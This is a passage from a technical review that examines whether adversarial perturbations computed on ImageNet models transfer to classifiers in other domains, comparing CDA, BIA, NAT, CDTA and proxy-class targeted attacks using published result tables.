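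This reasoning is sound up to a point, but it could be used to explain away any failure, because some untried attack might always do better. It would have real support if patterns computed in one domain did clearly more harm in another than random noise of the same size, and if better attacks brought cross-domain success closer to the in-domain level instead of raising both by the same factor. Most of the relevant evidence concerns untargeted attacks, and much of it comes from generator attacks.

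### How the generator learns

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, introduced the generator attack that later papers call CDA. Training repeats four steps:

1. The generator takes a training image x and returns a new image, which may differ from x by any amount.
2. A clipping step moves every pixel value back to within the budget of its original value. The result is x′.
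3. The source model, whose weights stay fixed, scores both x and x′.
4. A loss compares the two sets of scores, and its gradient adjusts the generator's weights to raise the loss.

After training, the attacker passes any picture through the generator once and clips the result. The training images need no labels, because y is the class the source model gives to the clean image. The attacker can therefore train the generator on paintings even if the source model has no suitable class for them.

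Naseer and colleagues replaced the usual cross-entropy with a "relativistic" version. Let a be the source model's raw scores for the clean image and a′ its scores for the perturbed one, with one score per class k:

ordinary loss = −log[ exp(a′_y) ÷ Σₖ exp(a′ₖ) ]

relativistic loss = −log[ exp(a′_y − a_y) ÷ Σₖ exp(a′ₖ − aₖ) ]

Suppose a model with three classes scores a clean picture 10 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for boat, and a slight perturbation changes the scores to 9, 3 and 0. The model still classifies the picture as a dog with near certainty, so the ordinary loss is only about 0.003. The relativistic loss is about 2.4, because the dog score has fallen and the cat score has risen. The gradient with respect to the dog score has a magnitude of about 0.91 under the relativistic loss and 0.003 under the ordinary one. The generator therefore gets a strong signal from any change in the scores,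 even when the source model was very confident about the clean picture.

Naseer and colleagues argue that a signal based on changes depends less on the kind of image. They trained generators on paintings against a ResNet-152 and tested them on four other models. Switching to the relativistic loss raised the fooling rate by 7 to 9 points, for example from 66.5% to 75.2% on DenseNet-121. All of these models were trained on ImageNet, so this test supports the loss as a way to improve transfer in general. They also divided ImageNet into two sets of 500 classes, and attacks trained with the relativistic loss transferred better to classes the source model had never learned.

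### Foreign images with an ImageNet source model

The paper's best-known claim is that generators trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images fool ImageNet classifiers with success rates of up to about 99% at a budget of 10. The 99% figures come from source models trained on ImageNet, and only the generator's training images came from another domain. This attacker is not restricted in the sense used here, because the source model was trained on the target's training data.

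The table gives fooling rates at a budget of 10. VGG-16 and VGG-19 are versions of the same older design with different numbers of layers.

| Source → target | Paintings | Comics | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 → VGG-16 (white-box) | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| VGG-16 → VGG-19 | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-152 | 47.9% | 58.2% | 52.6% |
| VGG-19 → ResNet-152 | 41.0% | 42.6% | 53.0% |
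| ResNet-152 → VGG-16 | 87.0% | 88.9% | 95.4% |
| ResNet-152 → VGG-19 | 85.9% | 88.8% | 93.3% |

In these tests, the attack reaches a 99% success rate only when the target is the source model or a closely related model. When the source is VGG-16 and the target is ResNet-152, the rate is about half that, regardless of which images the generator was trained on.

The columns differ much less than the rows. A generator trained on paintings or comics keeps at least 77% of the success of one trained on ImageNet photographs, and in one case comics worked better than photographs. Results are less consistent on hardened targets, where success rates are further below 100%. Naseer and colleagues tested three ImageNet models hardened by adversarial training, with Inception-v3 as the source and a perturbation budget of 16. The generator trained on paintings fooled them on 65% to 75% of images, the one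 trained on ImageNet on 36% to 61%, and the one trained on comics on 23% to 47%. These results support the shared-patterns view because they show that a generator can be trained on pictures unlike the ones it will attack. They do not show whether the source model can also come from a different domain.

### A source model trained on chest X-rays

Naseer and colleagues tested whether adversarial patterns are shared across domains using ChexNet, a DenseNet-121 trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. They trained generators against it on about 10,000 X-rays, 50,000 comics or 80,000 paintings, then used them to attack ImageNet models. Neither the source model's task nor the generators' training images came from ImageNet, so this attack is much closer to the restricted setting. The table compares the fooling rates with those of Gaussian noise.

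| Budget | Perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Gaussian noise | 23.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% |
| 10 | Generator, X-rays | 40.8% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| 10 | Generator, comics | 48.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |
| 16 | Gaussian noise | 33.8% | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| 16 | Generator, X-rays | 62.1% | 34.5% | 31.8% |
| 16 | Generator, comics | 67.8% | 51.8% | 50.4% |
| 32 | Gaussian noise | 61.1% | 47.2% | 39.9% |
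| 32 | Generator, X-rays | 88.1% | 62.2% | 59.5% |
| 32 | Generator, comics | 87.9% | 71.9% | 71.9% |

The X-ray generator beats noise in every comparison, so patterns learned from X-rays do partly transfer to photographs. At a budget of 10, however, its lead is 17 points on VGG-19 and less than 4 on the other two targets, where noise alone achieves more than four fifths of the generator's success rate. The lead on ResNet-50 grows to about 9 points at a budget of 16 and 15 at a budget of 32, but at 32 noise alone changes the predicted class of nearly half the images. The paper's conclusion gives success rates of about 88% and 72% for the X-ray and comics generators without mentioning that both figures come from the largest budget.

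Results in the same paper give a rough estimate of the success lost when the source model changes. With paintings as the training images and a budget of 10, a generator trained against an ImageNet ResNet-152 fooled VGG-19 on 85.9% of images and DenseNet-121 on 75.2%. A generator trained against ChexNet fooled them on 47.1% and 29.0%, which is 55% and 39% of the ResNet-152 rates, or 38% and 21% after subtracting the fooling rate of noise. The two source models also differ in architecture, but ChexNet shares its architecture with DenseNet-121, which should have helped against that target. Changing the source model's training therefore appears to reduce success far more than changing the generator's training images.

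Supporters of the shared-patterns view can reply that ChexNet is an unusually poor source. It learned a narrow medical task, and X-rays have little of the texture that Naseer and colleagues describe as important for fooling ImageNet models. An attacker can choose the richest source model available, which will usually be one trained on ImageNet. The better test would therefore start from an ImageNet model and attack models trained on other data.

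### Attacking features instead of scores

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, ran this test with a new attack, BIA. They describe the strength of CDA from X-rays to ImageNet as "still moderate", and suspect that a loss based on the last layer fits the generator too closely to the source domain. BIA keeps the same kind of generator but is a feature-space attack. Let f(x) be the source model's representation of x at one intermediate layer. Training lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed representations:

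cos(f(x′), f(x)) = f(x′) · f(x) ÷ ( ‖f(x′)‖ ‖f(x)‖ )

This value is 1 when the two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The formula uses no labels or classes, so the generator has no class boundaries to fit.

Zhang and colleagues added two optional modules. Random normalisation makes the training pictures vary more in brightness and contrast. ImageNet models usually subtract a fixed mean μ from the pixel values (on a scale from 0 to 1) and divide by a fixed standard deviation σ of about 0.23. The module first transforms both the clean and the perturbed image:

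RN(x) = σ · (x − μ′) ÷ σ′ + μ

It draws μ′ at random from values around 0.5, and σ′ from values around 0.75. When the source model applies its usual normalisation, σ and μ cancel, leaving (x − μ′) ÷ σ′. The source model therefore receives the picture at about 30% of its usual contrast and with varying brightness, and the generator has to find patterns that still work under these conditions.

Domain-agnostic attention changes which parts of the picture count. An intermediate layer consists of many channels, each of which responds to a different feature at each location. When the picture comes from a foreign domain, some channels respond mainly to the background. The module averages all C channels at each location and uses the size of the average as a weight:

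A(x) = | Σ_c f_c(x) | ÷ C

The loss becomes the cosine similarity between A(x) ⊙ f(x′) and A(x) ⊙ f(x), where ⊙ multiplies the values at matching locations. The average A(x) tends to be large on the main object, even in kinds of images that the source model wasn't trained on. The generator therefore mainly disrupts the object.

### Seven foreign domains

Zhang and colleagues trained each generator for one pass through ImageNet's 1.2 million training images and set the budget at 10. Four of the foreign test sets have broad classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain photographs 32 pixels across, in 10 and 100 classes. STL-10 has larger photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN has digits from house numbers. The other three test sets are fine-grained, so the target must distinguish closely related classes: 200 bird species, 196 car models and 100 aircraft variants.

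The table gives the target's accuracy with VGG-16 as the source model, averaged over three architectures for each fine-grained set. The ImageNet row is the in-domain reference and averages five targets, excluding VGG-16 and the closely related VGG-19. The last column is the share of correct answers lost, which is the fall in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy. This share equals the error rate if the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, and is otherwise slightly lower.

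| Target domain | Clean | CDA | BIA | BIA + attention | BIA + normalisation | Correct answers lost (last attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 66.4% | 57.4% | 55.2% | 52.8% | 44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3% | 32.4% | 22.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% | 72% |
| STL-10 | 77.6% | 72.9% | 69.5% | 70.0% | 67.6% | 13% |
| SVHN | 96.0% | 92.2% | 90.4% | 91.8% | 88.0% | 8% |
| Birds | 86.9% | 67.7% | 47.9% | 39.5% | 42.5% | 51% |
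| Cars | 93.6% | 77.7% | 59.9% | 47.7% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Aircraft | 92.1% | 64.4% | 45.4% | 34.7% | 38.2% | 59% |
| ImageNet | 75.6% | 44.6% | 33.8% | 26.8% | 24.2% | 68% |

The cross-domain results range from slightly above the in-domain reference to less than an eighth of it. Similarity to ImageNet does not predict the order of the results. STL-10 consists of photographs of everyday subjects, but it is almost as hard to attack as the house numbers. Random variation between training runs is too small to explain the differences, since Zhang and colleagues trained with five random seeds and found standard deviations of at most about two points.

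The comparison between attacks is more favourable to the shared-patterns view. The next table uses the same VGG-16 source and shows the share of correct answers lost on ImageNet and across the nine fine-grained targets. PGD is the basic step-by-step attack from a random starting point, and DIM adds momentum and random changes to the input.

| Attack | ImageNet targets | Fine-grained targets | Ratio |
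|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 29% | 7% | 25% |
| DIM | 67% | 21% | 32% |
| CDA | 41% | 23% | 56% |
| BIA | 55% | 44% | 79% |
| BIA + normalisation | 68% | 52% | 77% |
| BIA + attention | 65% | 55% | 86% |

DIM and BIA with random normalisation do equal damage on ImageNet, but BIA does about two and a half times as much on the fine-grained datasets. An owner who tested a bird classifier only with DIM would have badly underestimated the danger, even though DIM is a strong attack in-domain. As the shared-patterns view predicts, the loss of success across domains depends on the attack as well as the two domains, and optimising a better objective removes much of that loss.

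These ratios are not true retained shares, because the ImageNet and fine-grained targets are different models. Fine-grained classifiers might simply be easier or harder to fool from any source. An appendix by Zhang and colleagues helps here, because it includes generators trained against a ResNet-50 that had itself learned the 200 bird species. Combined with their main results, it gives in-domain and cross-domain figures for the same two bird classifiers, whose average clean accuracy is 86.7%:

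| Source model | BIA | BIA + attention | BIA + normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds (in-domain) | 40.4% | 29.6% | 42.9% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 55.5% | 46.8% | 50.6% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 52.5% | 46.3% | 45.7% |
| DenseNet-169, ImageNet | 34.2% | 32.5% | 39.6% |

Dividing the falls in accuracy gives retained shares of 67% to 82% for VGG-16, 71% to 93% for ResNet-152 and 95% to 113% for DenseNet-169. With DenseNet-169, the best ImageNet source, the attacker loses almost nothing by having no bird classifier. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a matched comparison, and it provides the strongest single result in favour of shared patterns.

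The comparison probably makes the foreign source look better than it is. The in-domain generator trained on only 5,794 pictures, while the ImageNet generators had 1.2 million, although those 5,794 came from the bird test set itself, which would have helped. The source architectures also differ, and the table shows how much architecture affects success. An in-domain source with a DenseNet-169 architecture and more pictures might have done considerably better.

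Transfer in the opposite direction was weaker. Generators trained on birds left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 83% to 84%, whereas generators trained on ImageNet with the same methods reduced it to between 53% and 72%, depending on the source model. On ImageNet, the best bird generator reduced average accuracy from 74.2% to 37.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the generator needs a large dataset, which agrees with what Inkawhich and colleagues found for small source domains. The patterns may be shared, but a narrow source model is poorly suited to finding them.

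A stronger attack helps more in some domains than in others. Zhang and colleagues also trained generators against four ImageNet models at once. Plain BIA then reduced one bird classifier's accuracy to 29.2%, compared with 53.0% when trained against VGG-16 alone, and the accuracy of the corresponding car and aircraft classifiers fell by about 23 points more than with VGG-16 alone. CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by only another 2.4 points, to 55.0%. House numbers remained hard to attack, with accuracy at 81.7% in the attack's best case. If weak attacks were the whole explanation for low cross-domain success, the largest improvements should have come where success was lowest, but they came on the bird, car and aircraft classifiers.

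### Targets trained from scratch

Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *CDTA*, returned to step-by-step attacks but changed how the source model learns. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet using contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar representations to two altered versions of one picture. This training uses no labels, which keeps the network from adapting to a particular set of classes. They aimed to balance the network's reliance on shape and texture, so they left out alterations that strongly affect colour, such as conversion to greyscale, and filtered fine detail out of the training images.

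The attack looks for a perturbation that maximises

Σ over layers ℓ of ‖h_ℓ(x + δ) − h_ℓ(x)‖ ÷ ‖h_ℓ(x)‖ − cos(h(x + δ), h(x))

where h_ℓ is the representation at layer ℓ and h is the final output. The first part is the distance term that FDA also uses, summed over several layers. Each of the 30 steps applies a random crop or resize before computing the gradient, and smooths the resulting step with a blur.

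Li and colleagues attacked 16 models, four architectures on each of four datasets, and trained all of them from scratch. This rules out one explanation for success, that the target started from ImageNet weights and so shared part of its training with the source. The budget was 16. The table gives average success rates. MI-FGSM is the untargeted form of the momentum attack in TMIM, and the last three rows use the CDTA attack with different source models.

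| Attack | Flowers | Birds | Comic books | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 16.8% | 18.3% | 35.2% | 44.7% |
| BIA + attention | 19.0% | 41.3% | 67.6% | 83.5% |
| CDA | 21.3% | 57.4% | 74.4% | 88.5% |
| CDTA attack, ordinary classifier as source | 11.3% | 64.8% | 66.6% | 79.5% |
| CDTA attack, standard contrastive source | 6.7% | 17.8% | 26.1% | 40.9% |
| CDTA attack, modified contrastive source | 27.8% | 81.6% | 83.8% | 94.2% |

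The last three rows test the shared-patterns view by changing only how the source model was trained, while keeping the targets and source domain the same. Success on the bird classifiers ranges from 17.8% to 81.6%. Testing only the standard contrastive source would have suggested a large barrier between domains, but most of it disappears with a different training method. The bird classifiers share no weights with ImageNet models, so the 81.6% success rate is also hard to explain unless some weakness arises independently in both domains.

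The flower results show the method's limits. The best attack succeeds on 27.8% of images, even with a larger budget than Zhang and colleagues used. Li and colleagues do not explain why all the attacks do badly on flowers. They also trained no source model on flowers, so it is unclear whether these classifiers resist attacks from other domains in particular or attacks in general. The high figures for birds and food also lack an in-domain attack for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the possible success CDTA achieves there.

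CDTA's lead over the two generators may be somewhat too large, because Li and colleagues blurred the generators' output to help it transfer. When Zhang and colleagues blurred CDA's output in the same way, the attack usually became weaker. With a VGG-16 source, for example, CIFAR-10 accuracy under CDA was 66.4% without the blur and 86.7% with it. The blur may also help explain why CDA beats BIA on all four datasets here but lost to it almost everywhere in Zhang and colleagues' tests. It does not affect the comparison among CDTA's own source models.

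### Whether newer generators have narrowed the gap

The bird, car and aircraft classifiers have since become a standard test, so researchers can track progress on the same targets. *AIM* (2025), for example, uses the same approach for untargeted attacks, with a VGG-16 source, ImageNet training images and a budget of 10.

In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) compared six generators on all nine classifiers. They designed their own attack after observing that BIA and LTP, an earlier generator that pushes intermediate representations apart by plain distance, both add nearly the same circular texture to every picture. In the layer that LTP attacks, about 83% of the 512 channels hardly change, so the attack depends on whether the target is sensitive to that one kind of texture. NAT instead trains a separate generator for each channel. Nakka and Alahi first trained 512 generators briefly on about 3%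 of ImageNet's training images, kept the 40 that transferred best to a DenseNet-121, and then trained those fully.

NAT can try up to 40 images on the target, and the attack counts as a success if any of them works. A restricted attacker cannot check which one worked, so only the results for the top-ranked generator apply. The table compares these results with those of earlier attacks. The first column of figures is the average fooling rate on 16 convolutional ImageNet models, and the second is the share of correct answers that the nine fine-grained classifiers lost.

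| Attack | ImageNet targets, fooling rate | Fine-grained targets, correct answers lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA (2019) | 60.9% | 22% | 36% |
| LTP (2021) | 71.5% | 45% | 63% |
| BIA (2022) | 64.8% | 44% | 68% |
| NAT (2025), one image | 84.0% | 55% | 65% |

The ratios mix two measures, so their values mean little, but their trend is informative. The gap narrowed sharply when generators moved from final scores to intermediate features, and has hardly changed since. NAT beats BIA by 19 points in-domain and 11 points cross-domain, which is roughly proportional, so it is a stronger attack in both settings but no less dependent on the domain.

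Even NAT's improvement on the foreign test sets depends on which baseline it is compared with. Nakka and Alahi compared it with plain BIA, which left the nine classifiers with an average accuracy of 50.9%, while NAT left them with 40.9%. But in the 2022 paper, BIA with domain-agnostic attention had already reached 40.7% from the same source architecture and 20.8% from a DenseNet-169 source. On these targets, using a better source model lowered accuracy far more than three years of work on the generator's objective did.

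Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, also changed the source model. They trained one generator against two vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another. Both had learned from ImageNet without labels, but one tends to represent overall shape and the other local texture. On six convolutional ImageNet targets, the average fooling rate was about 92%, compared with 84% for BIA trained against a DenseNet-169. The gains on transformer targets were much larger. Across the foreign domains, Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of about 6% over earlier generators, similar to the gain on convolutional ImageNet models. As with NAT, there is little sign that the gap between domains has become smaller.

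*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a 2026 review and benchmark, finds that generator attacks transfer across diverse models but that their effectiveness varies with the training objective. A change of architecture is often a larger obstacle than a change of domain. With VGG-16 as its source and one adversarial image per input, NAT fooled seven transformer models on an average of only 25.0% of images, although they had learned the same ImageNet classes as the source. It did more than twice as much damage to the convolutional bird, car and aircraft classifiers. This supports the view that a change of domain is a limited barrier. However, Nakka and Alahi point out that all the fine-grained targets in the standard test belong to the ResNet family, so the results may not hold for targets in other domains that use other architectures.

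### Whether the test sets are easy to disturb

A sceptic may doubt that these results measure transfer. Tiny pictures contain little information, so a perturbation of a given size may destroy more of it. Fine-grained classifiers separate species or car models that look nearly alike, so a small disturbance might change the predicted class to a similar one. If so, almost any perturbation would succeed, and the high success rates would not be evidence of shared patterns.

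A comparison with noise at the same perturbation budget would settle much of this, but Zhang and colleagues' main comparisons do not include one. PGD is a usable substitute because it transfers poorly and had the same budget. The table compares the share of correct answers lost under PGD and under BIA with random normalisation, both using VGG-16 as the source model.

| Target domain | PGD | BIA + normalisation |
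|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 35% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15% | 44% |
| Aircraft | 9% | 59% |
| Birds | 8% | 51% |
| Cars | 5% | 48% |
| STL-10 | 4% | 13% |
| SVHN | 1% | 8% |

The sceptic is partly right about CIFAR-100. It loses a third of its correct answers even under a poor attack, so its 72% should not count as evidence that ImageNet patterns transfer to it perfectly. Small images alone cannot be the cause, because the CIFAR-10 and house-number images are just as small, yet CIFAR-10 loses much less under both attacks and the house numbers lose almost nothing. CIFAR-100's larger number of classes may be part of the reason.

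The fine-grained sets do much better on this check, since PGD removes only 5% to 9% of their classifiers' correct answers, while BIA removes about half. These classifiers tolerate a perturbation of this size well unless it has the right structure. The flower classifiers tested by Li and colleagues support the same conclusion, because they had to distinguish 102 kinds of flower and still resisted every attack better than the other targets. The objection is stronger for food, where even the weakest source model in the CDTA comparison reached 41%. Li and colleagues do not report clean accuracy, so the classifiers may have made some of those errors before the attack.

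PGD is an imperfect control because it produces fine-grained noise, whereas the generators produce larger repeating textures. A bird classifier might be sensitive to any such texture, whatever model it came from. A generator trained against a network with random weights would test this, because its patterns would contain nothing learned from ImageNet. In these results, mistaking one sparrow for another also counts the same as mistaking it for a penguin, although the first error is much easier to cause. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer gains little from a pattern that only disrupts features. According to *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), only untargeted cross-domain attacks had been possible until then.

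## Whether targeted attacks survive when the classes differ

Four years earlier, in 2021, Inkawhich and colleagues had already tried targeted attacks across domains, aiming to steer target models towards classes that their source models had never learned. For example, an attacker might want a scene classifier to label an image "campsite" when the source model classifies objects and has no campsite class. If adversarial patterns depend on one dataset and its classes, this attacker can still cause errors but cannot choose which ones. If the patterns come from features that many networks learn, the attacker should be able to target a source class with similar features instead, perhaps "tent".

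### A stand-in for the missing class

The 2021 method has two stages. The attacker first sends ordinary, unperturbed images of every source class through the target model and notes the predicted classes. The results form a class correspondence matrix:

M(a, b) = share of the images of source class a that the target model assigns to class b

The target assigns every image to one of its own classes, even when the image shows something it wasn't trained to recognize. Suppose a target with no lizard class labels 60 of 100 lizard photographs "snake". Then M(lizard, snake) is 0.6, and lizard is a natural proxy class for an attacker who wants the target to output "snake".

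In the second stage, the attacker perturbs a picture of something else, such as a monkey, until the source model responds to it as it would to a lizard. TMIM, the output-layer attack described earlier, and FDA, the feature-space attack, can both do this by targeting the proxy instead of the chosen class. The attack succeeds if the target model then classifies the picture as a snake.

A high entry in the matrix shows only that the target classifies real images of lizards as snakes. The attack also needs the target to respond the same way to faint lizard features that the attacker computed on a different network.

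### Thirty classes, none of them shared

Inkawhich and colleagues built 30 broad classes, each from five ImageNet classes, and divided them between source and target in two ways. Test 1 separates closely related classes. The source models learn lizards, house cats, small vehicles, hounds and spaniels, among others, while the targets learn snakes, big cats, large vehicles, terriers and retrievers. Test 2 mostly keeps related classes together, so the source models get all four groups of dogs and the targets get both groups of cats and both groups of road vehicles. This leaves an attacker in Test 2 with fewer good proxies for the target classes.

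Each attack used a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 together as source models, with a budget of 16 and ten steps. Inkawhich and colleagues chose FDA's layers by running attacks between these two models, so the tuning needed no access to the target models. They picked the pairs of chosen class and proxy with the strongest correspondence, 11 in Test 1 and ten in Test 2. In each test they attacked six target architectures, using about 3,300 correctly classified images per pair.

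The table shows some of these pairs, with the error rate followed by the targeted success rate, averaged over the six targets.

| Test | Chosen class | Proxy class | TMIM | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terrier or retriever | Spaniel | 27.6% / 13.8% | 75.4% / 69.2% |
| 1 | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 26.3% / 6.2% | 75.8% / 65.3% |
| 1 | Snake | Lizard | 31.6% / 12.3% | 69.8% / 56.5% |
| 1 | Big cat | House cat | 29.8% / 11.3% | 74.1% / 54.1% |
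| 1 | Beetle | Insect | 29.6% / 8.1% | 68.0% / 32.0% |
| 1 | Beetle | Spider | 24.5% / 2.5% | 45.9% / 5.7% |
| 1 | Large vehicle | Boat | 25.2% / 1.1% | 59.9% / 2.1% |
| 1 | Average of all 11 pairs | | 27.1% / 7.3% | 63.5% / 32.5% |
| 2 | Large vehicle | Train | 29.5% / 8.1% | 60.8% / 44.8% |
| 2 | Spider | Insect | 28.2% / 7.0% | 55.7% / 44.4% |
| 2 | Spider | Beetle | 26.4% / 5.0% | 50.7% / 27.8% |
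| 2 | Large vehicle | Boat | 27.5% / 3.0% | 48.0% / 6.3% |
| 2 | Average of all ten pairs | | 27.1% / 5.2% | 54.5% / 21.1% |

An attacker can clearly steer the attack toward a chosen class. When FDA aimed at large vehicles through small vehicles, it reached 65.3%, compared with about 5.4% expected by chance. The two rows for large vehicles in Test 1 also show that these targets don't simply label any damaged picture "large vehicle". When FDA aimed at boats instead, it still caused errors on 59.9% of images, but only 2.1% became large vehicles, which is below chance.

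The boat result also shows the method's main weakness, because the attack failed even though boats and large vehicles had one of the strongest correspondences in the matrix. Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that a strong correspondence is not sufficient for a targeted attack to transfer. They also assume that it is necessary, but they tested no weakly matched pairs.

The target's other classes may explain some of the failures. In Test 2, "spider" is the target's only class of land arthropods, and pictures perturbed towards insects or beetles are often classified as spiders. In Test 1, the target has classes for beetles, butterflies and crabs, so pictures perturbed towards spiders could plausibly fall into several classes, and only 5.7% are classified as beetles. If this explanation is right, the best proxy depends on all of the target's classes, not just on how similar the two paired classes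 are.

FDA's average targeted success falls by about a third from Test 1 to Test 2, and its highest success for any pair falls from 69.2% to 44.8%. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to the smaller conceptual overlap in Test 2, which leaves fewer shared features to exploit. Two pairs that occur in both tests support this explanation. Clothing through musical instruments reached 8.9% in Test 1 and 8.2% in Test 2, and large vehicles through boats reached 2.1% and 6.3%. Neither pair did much worse in Test 2, so the lower average comes mainly from the loss of the pairs with high success.

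Inkawhich and colleagues call the best Test 1 results notable because some of the highest targeted rates in standard ImageNet tests, where all classes are shared, were only about 50%. That comparison is too generous, since hitting a chosen class out of 1,000 is much harder than hitting one of 15 broad ones. Their own 2020 experiments are a better comparison because they also used 15 broad classes. The next table includes only DenseNet targets and versions of FDA without the cross-entropy term.

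| Relation between source and target models | Targeted success |
|---|---|
| Same classes, same photographs (2020) | 75.4% |
| Ten shared class names, no shared photographs (2020) | 61.9% |
| No shared classes, Test 1 pairs (2021) | 39.3% |
| No shared classes, Test 2 pairs (2021) | 21.5% |

The rows differ in more than class overlap: the 2021 attacks also used two source models instead of one and aimed only at hand-picked pairs. Both differences favour the attacker, so the true decline is probably steeper. Even with these advantages, losing the shared class names appears to reduce the attacker's success more than losing the shared photographs did.

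Success rates also varied widely around these averages, depending on the class of the picture under attack. When Inkawhich and colleagues targeted "snake" by steering pictures towards lizards, they succeeded with 84% of monkey pictures but only 32% of clothing pictures. When they targeted "beetle" by steering pictures towards insects, the rate ranged from 51% for terriers to 16% for fungi. No class of clean picture was the easiest to attack for every pair, so an attacker could not use the results for one target to choose pictures for another.

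### From ImageNet objects to Places365 scenes

Both tests use only ImageNet photographs. The third experiment in the 2021 paper uses Places365, a collection of photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene, such as barns, churches and playgrounds. The source models were a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a VGG-16, all trained on ImageNet and attacked together. The targets were three publicly available Places365 classifiers. Inkawhich and colleagues chose 20 pairs from the correspondence matrix. In eight, the same class exists in both collections, and in the other twelve the proxy is only related in meaning. The table gives the results averaged over the three targets.

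| Places365 class | ImageNet proxy | TMIM, targeted | FDA, error | FDA, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe shop | Shoe shop | 3.5% | 94.8% | 80.8% |
| Fountain | Fountain | 8.9% | 91.0% | 71.4% |
| Carousel | Carousel | 4.9% | 93.7% | 63.0% |
| Volcano | Volcano | 0.7% | 79.5% | 32.2% |
| Boathouse | Boathouse | 1.0% | 86.0% | 30.6% |
| Bookstore | Bookshop | 2.4% | 90.4% | 29.6% |
| Butcher's shop | Butcher's shop | 1.5% | 90.1% | 21.3% |
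| Barn | Barn | 2.0% | 85.1% | 20.9% |
| **Average, shared classes** | | **3.1%** | **88.8%** | **43.7%** |
| Campsite | Mountain tent | 2.0% | 88.9% | 59.5% |
| Bedchamber | Four-poster bed | 10.2% | 92.0% | 55.3% |
| Deep ocean | Coral reef | 3.0% | 86.2% | 37.3% |
| Amusement arcade | Slot machine | 5.1% | 92.7% | 34.9% |
| Railroad track | Freight car | 1.9% | 80.4% | 28.7% |
| Baseball field | Ballplayer | 0.1% | 76.6% | 22.0% |
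| Jail cell | Prison | 1.9% | 77.2% | 19.5% |
| Church | Altar | 0.6% | 93.4% | 14.1% |
| Florist's shop | Daisy | 0.1% | 81.4% | 13.1% |
| Playground | Swing | 1.8% | 75.6% | 12.9% |
| Lighthouse | Beacon | 0.5% | 76.3% | 12.7% |
| Hot spring | Geyser | 0.1% | 83.7% | 6.6% |
| **Average, other classes** | | **2.3%** | **83.7%** | **26.4%** |

Replacing a shared class with a related one lowers the average error rate FDA causes from 88.8% to 83.7%, a relative drop of about 6%. It lowers the targeted success rate from 43.7% to 26.4%, a relative drop of about 40%. The perturbation therefore causes almost as many errors without a shared class, but the proportion of those errors that match the attacker's intended answer falls from 49% to 32%.

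The gap between causing an error and producing a chosen class is clearest for churches. When FDA aimed at altars, the target models misclassified 93.4% of the pictures, one of the highest error rates in the table, but labeled only 14.1% as churches. To cause an error, the perturbation has to overwhelm the features that identify the original scene, and strong features of almost any other kind will do that. Those features produce the label "church" only if they also fit churches better than any of the other 363 wrong classes.

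The targeted rates are still far above chance, which is about 0.2% with 365 classes, but that baseline is too low if the chosen classes are common wrong answers. The TMIM results partly test this. TMIM made the target models misclassify more than half the pictures for every pair, but in 13 of the 20 pairs the models assigned the chosen class to at most 2% of the pictures. Most of these classes are therefore not common wrong answers in general. "Bedchamber" may be an exception, since TMIM produced it 10.2% of the time.

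The gap between shared and related classes is uncertain because there are few pairs and their results vary widely. Success ranges from 20.9% to 80.8% for the shared classes and from 6.6% to 59.5% for the related ones. Campsite, paired with mountain tent, had a higher success rate than five of the eight shared classes. A gap of 17 points would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. The division is also debatable, because ImageNet's "beacon" class consists of lighthouses. Moving that pair to the shared group changes the averages to 40.3% for shared classes and 27.6% for related ones.

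Neither average is a retained share, because calculating one would require a source model trained on Places365, which the experiment didn't have. The error rates should also be read with caution, because these targets seem easy to disturb. TMIM caused errors on about 58% of pictures here, compared with 27% in the two tests with 15 broad classes. There is also no comparison with random noise.

### How much the chosen pairs and the queries helped

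The published averages describe an attacker who can choose which class to aim for, and who is therefore in a much better position than one who needs a particular class. The 11 pairs in Test 1 cover only nine of the target's 15 classes, and the ten pairs in Test 2 cover seven. In Test 2, FDA exceeded 20% for only four classes: large vehicle, spider, mustelid (weasels and their relatives) and house cat. The Places365 experiment covers 20 of 365 classes. Nobody knows how the attack would do on the other 345, but Inkawhich and colleagues expect little from pairs with a weak correspondence.

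This attack is not fully restricted because building the correspondence matrix requires queries, and it can require many. For Places365, Inkawhich and colleagues passed the whole ImageNet validation set through a target-domain model, which took 50,000 queries (50 images for each of 1,000 classes). An attacker could use far fewer by testing only the plausible proxies.

An attacker without any queries would have to guess which classes to pair, which would have worked surprisingly well in Test 1. From the names alone, one might pair large vehicles with small ones, snakes with lizards, big cats with house cats, beetles with insects, and terriers and retrievers with spaniels. FDA's targeted success averages 55.4% on these five pairs and 13.4% on the six less obvious pairs that the matrix suggested. The queries mostly added pairs that did not work well, so the attacker would lose little by skipping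 the queries. However, the split between obvious and less obvious pairs benefits from hindsight, and the attacker must still know or guess that the target has the class in question.

Inkawhich and colleagues found that the pattern of correspondences hardly changed between target architectures, so an attacker who knew it for one model could reuse it against another trained on the same data. This helps only an attacker who already has access to a model from the target's domain.

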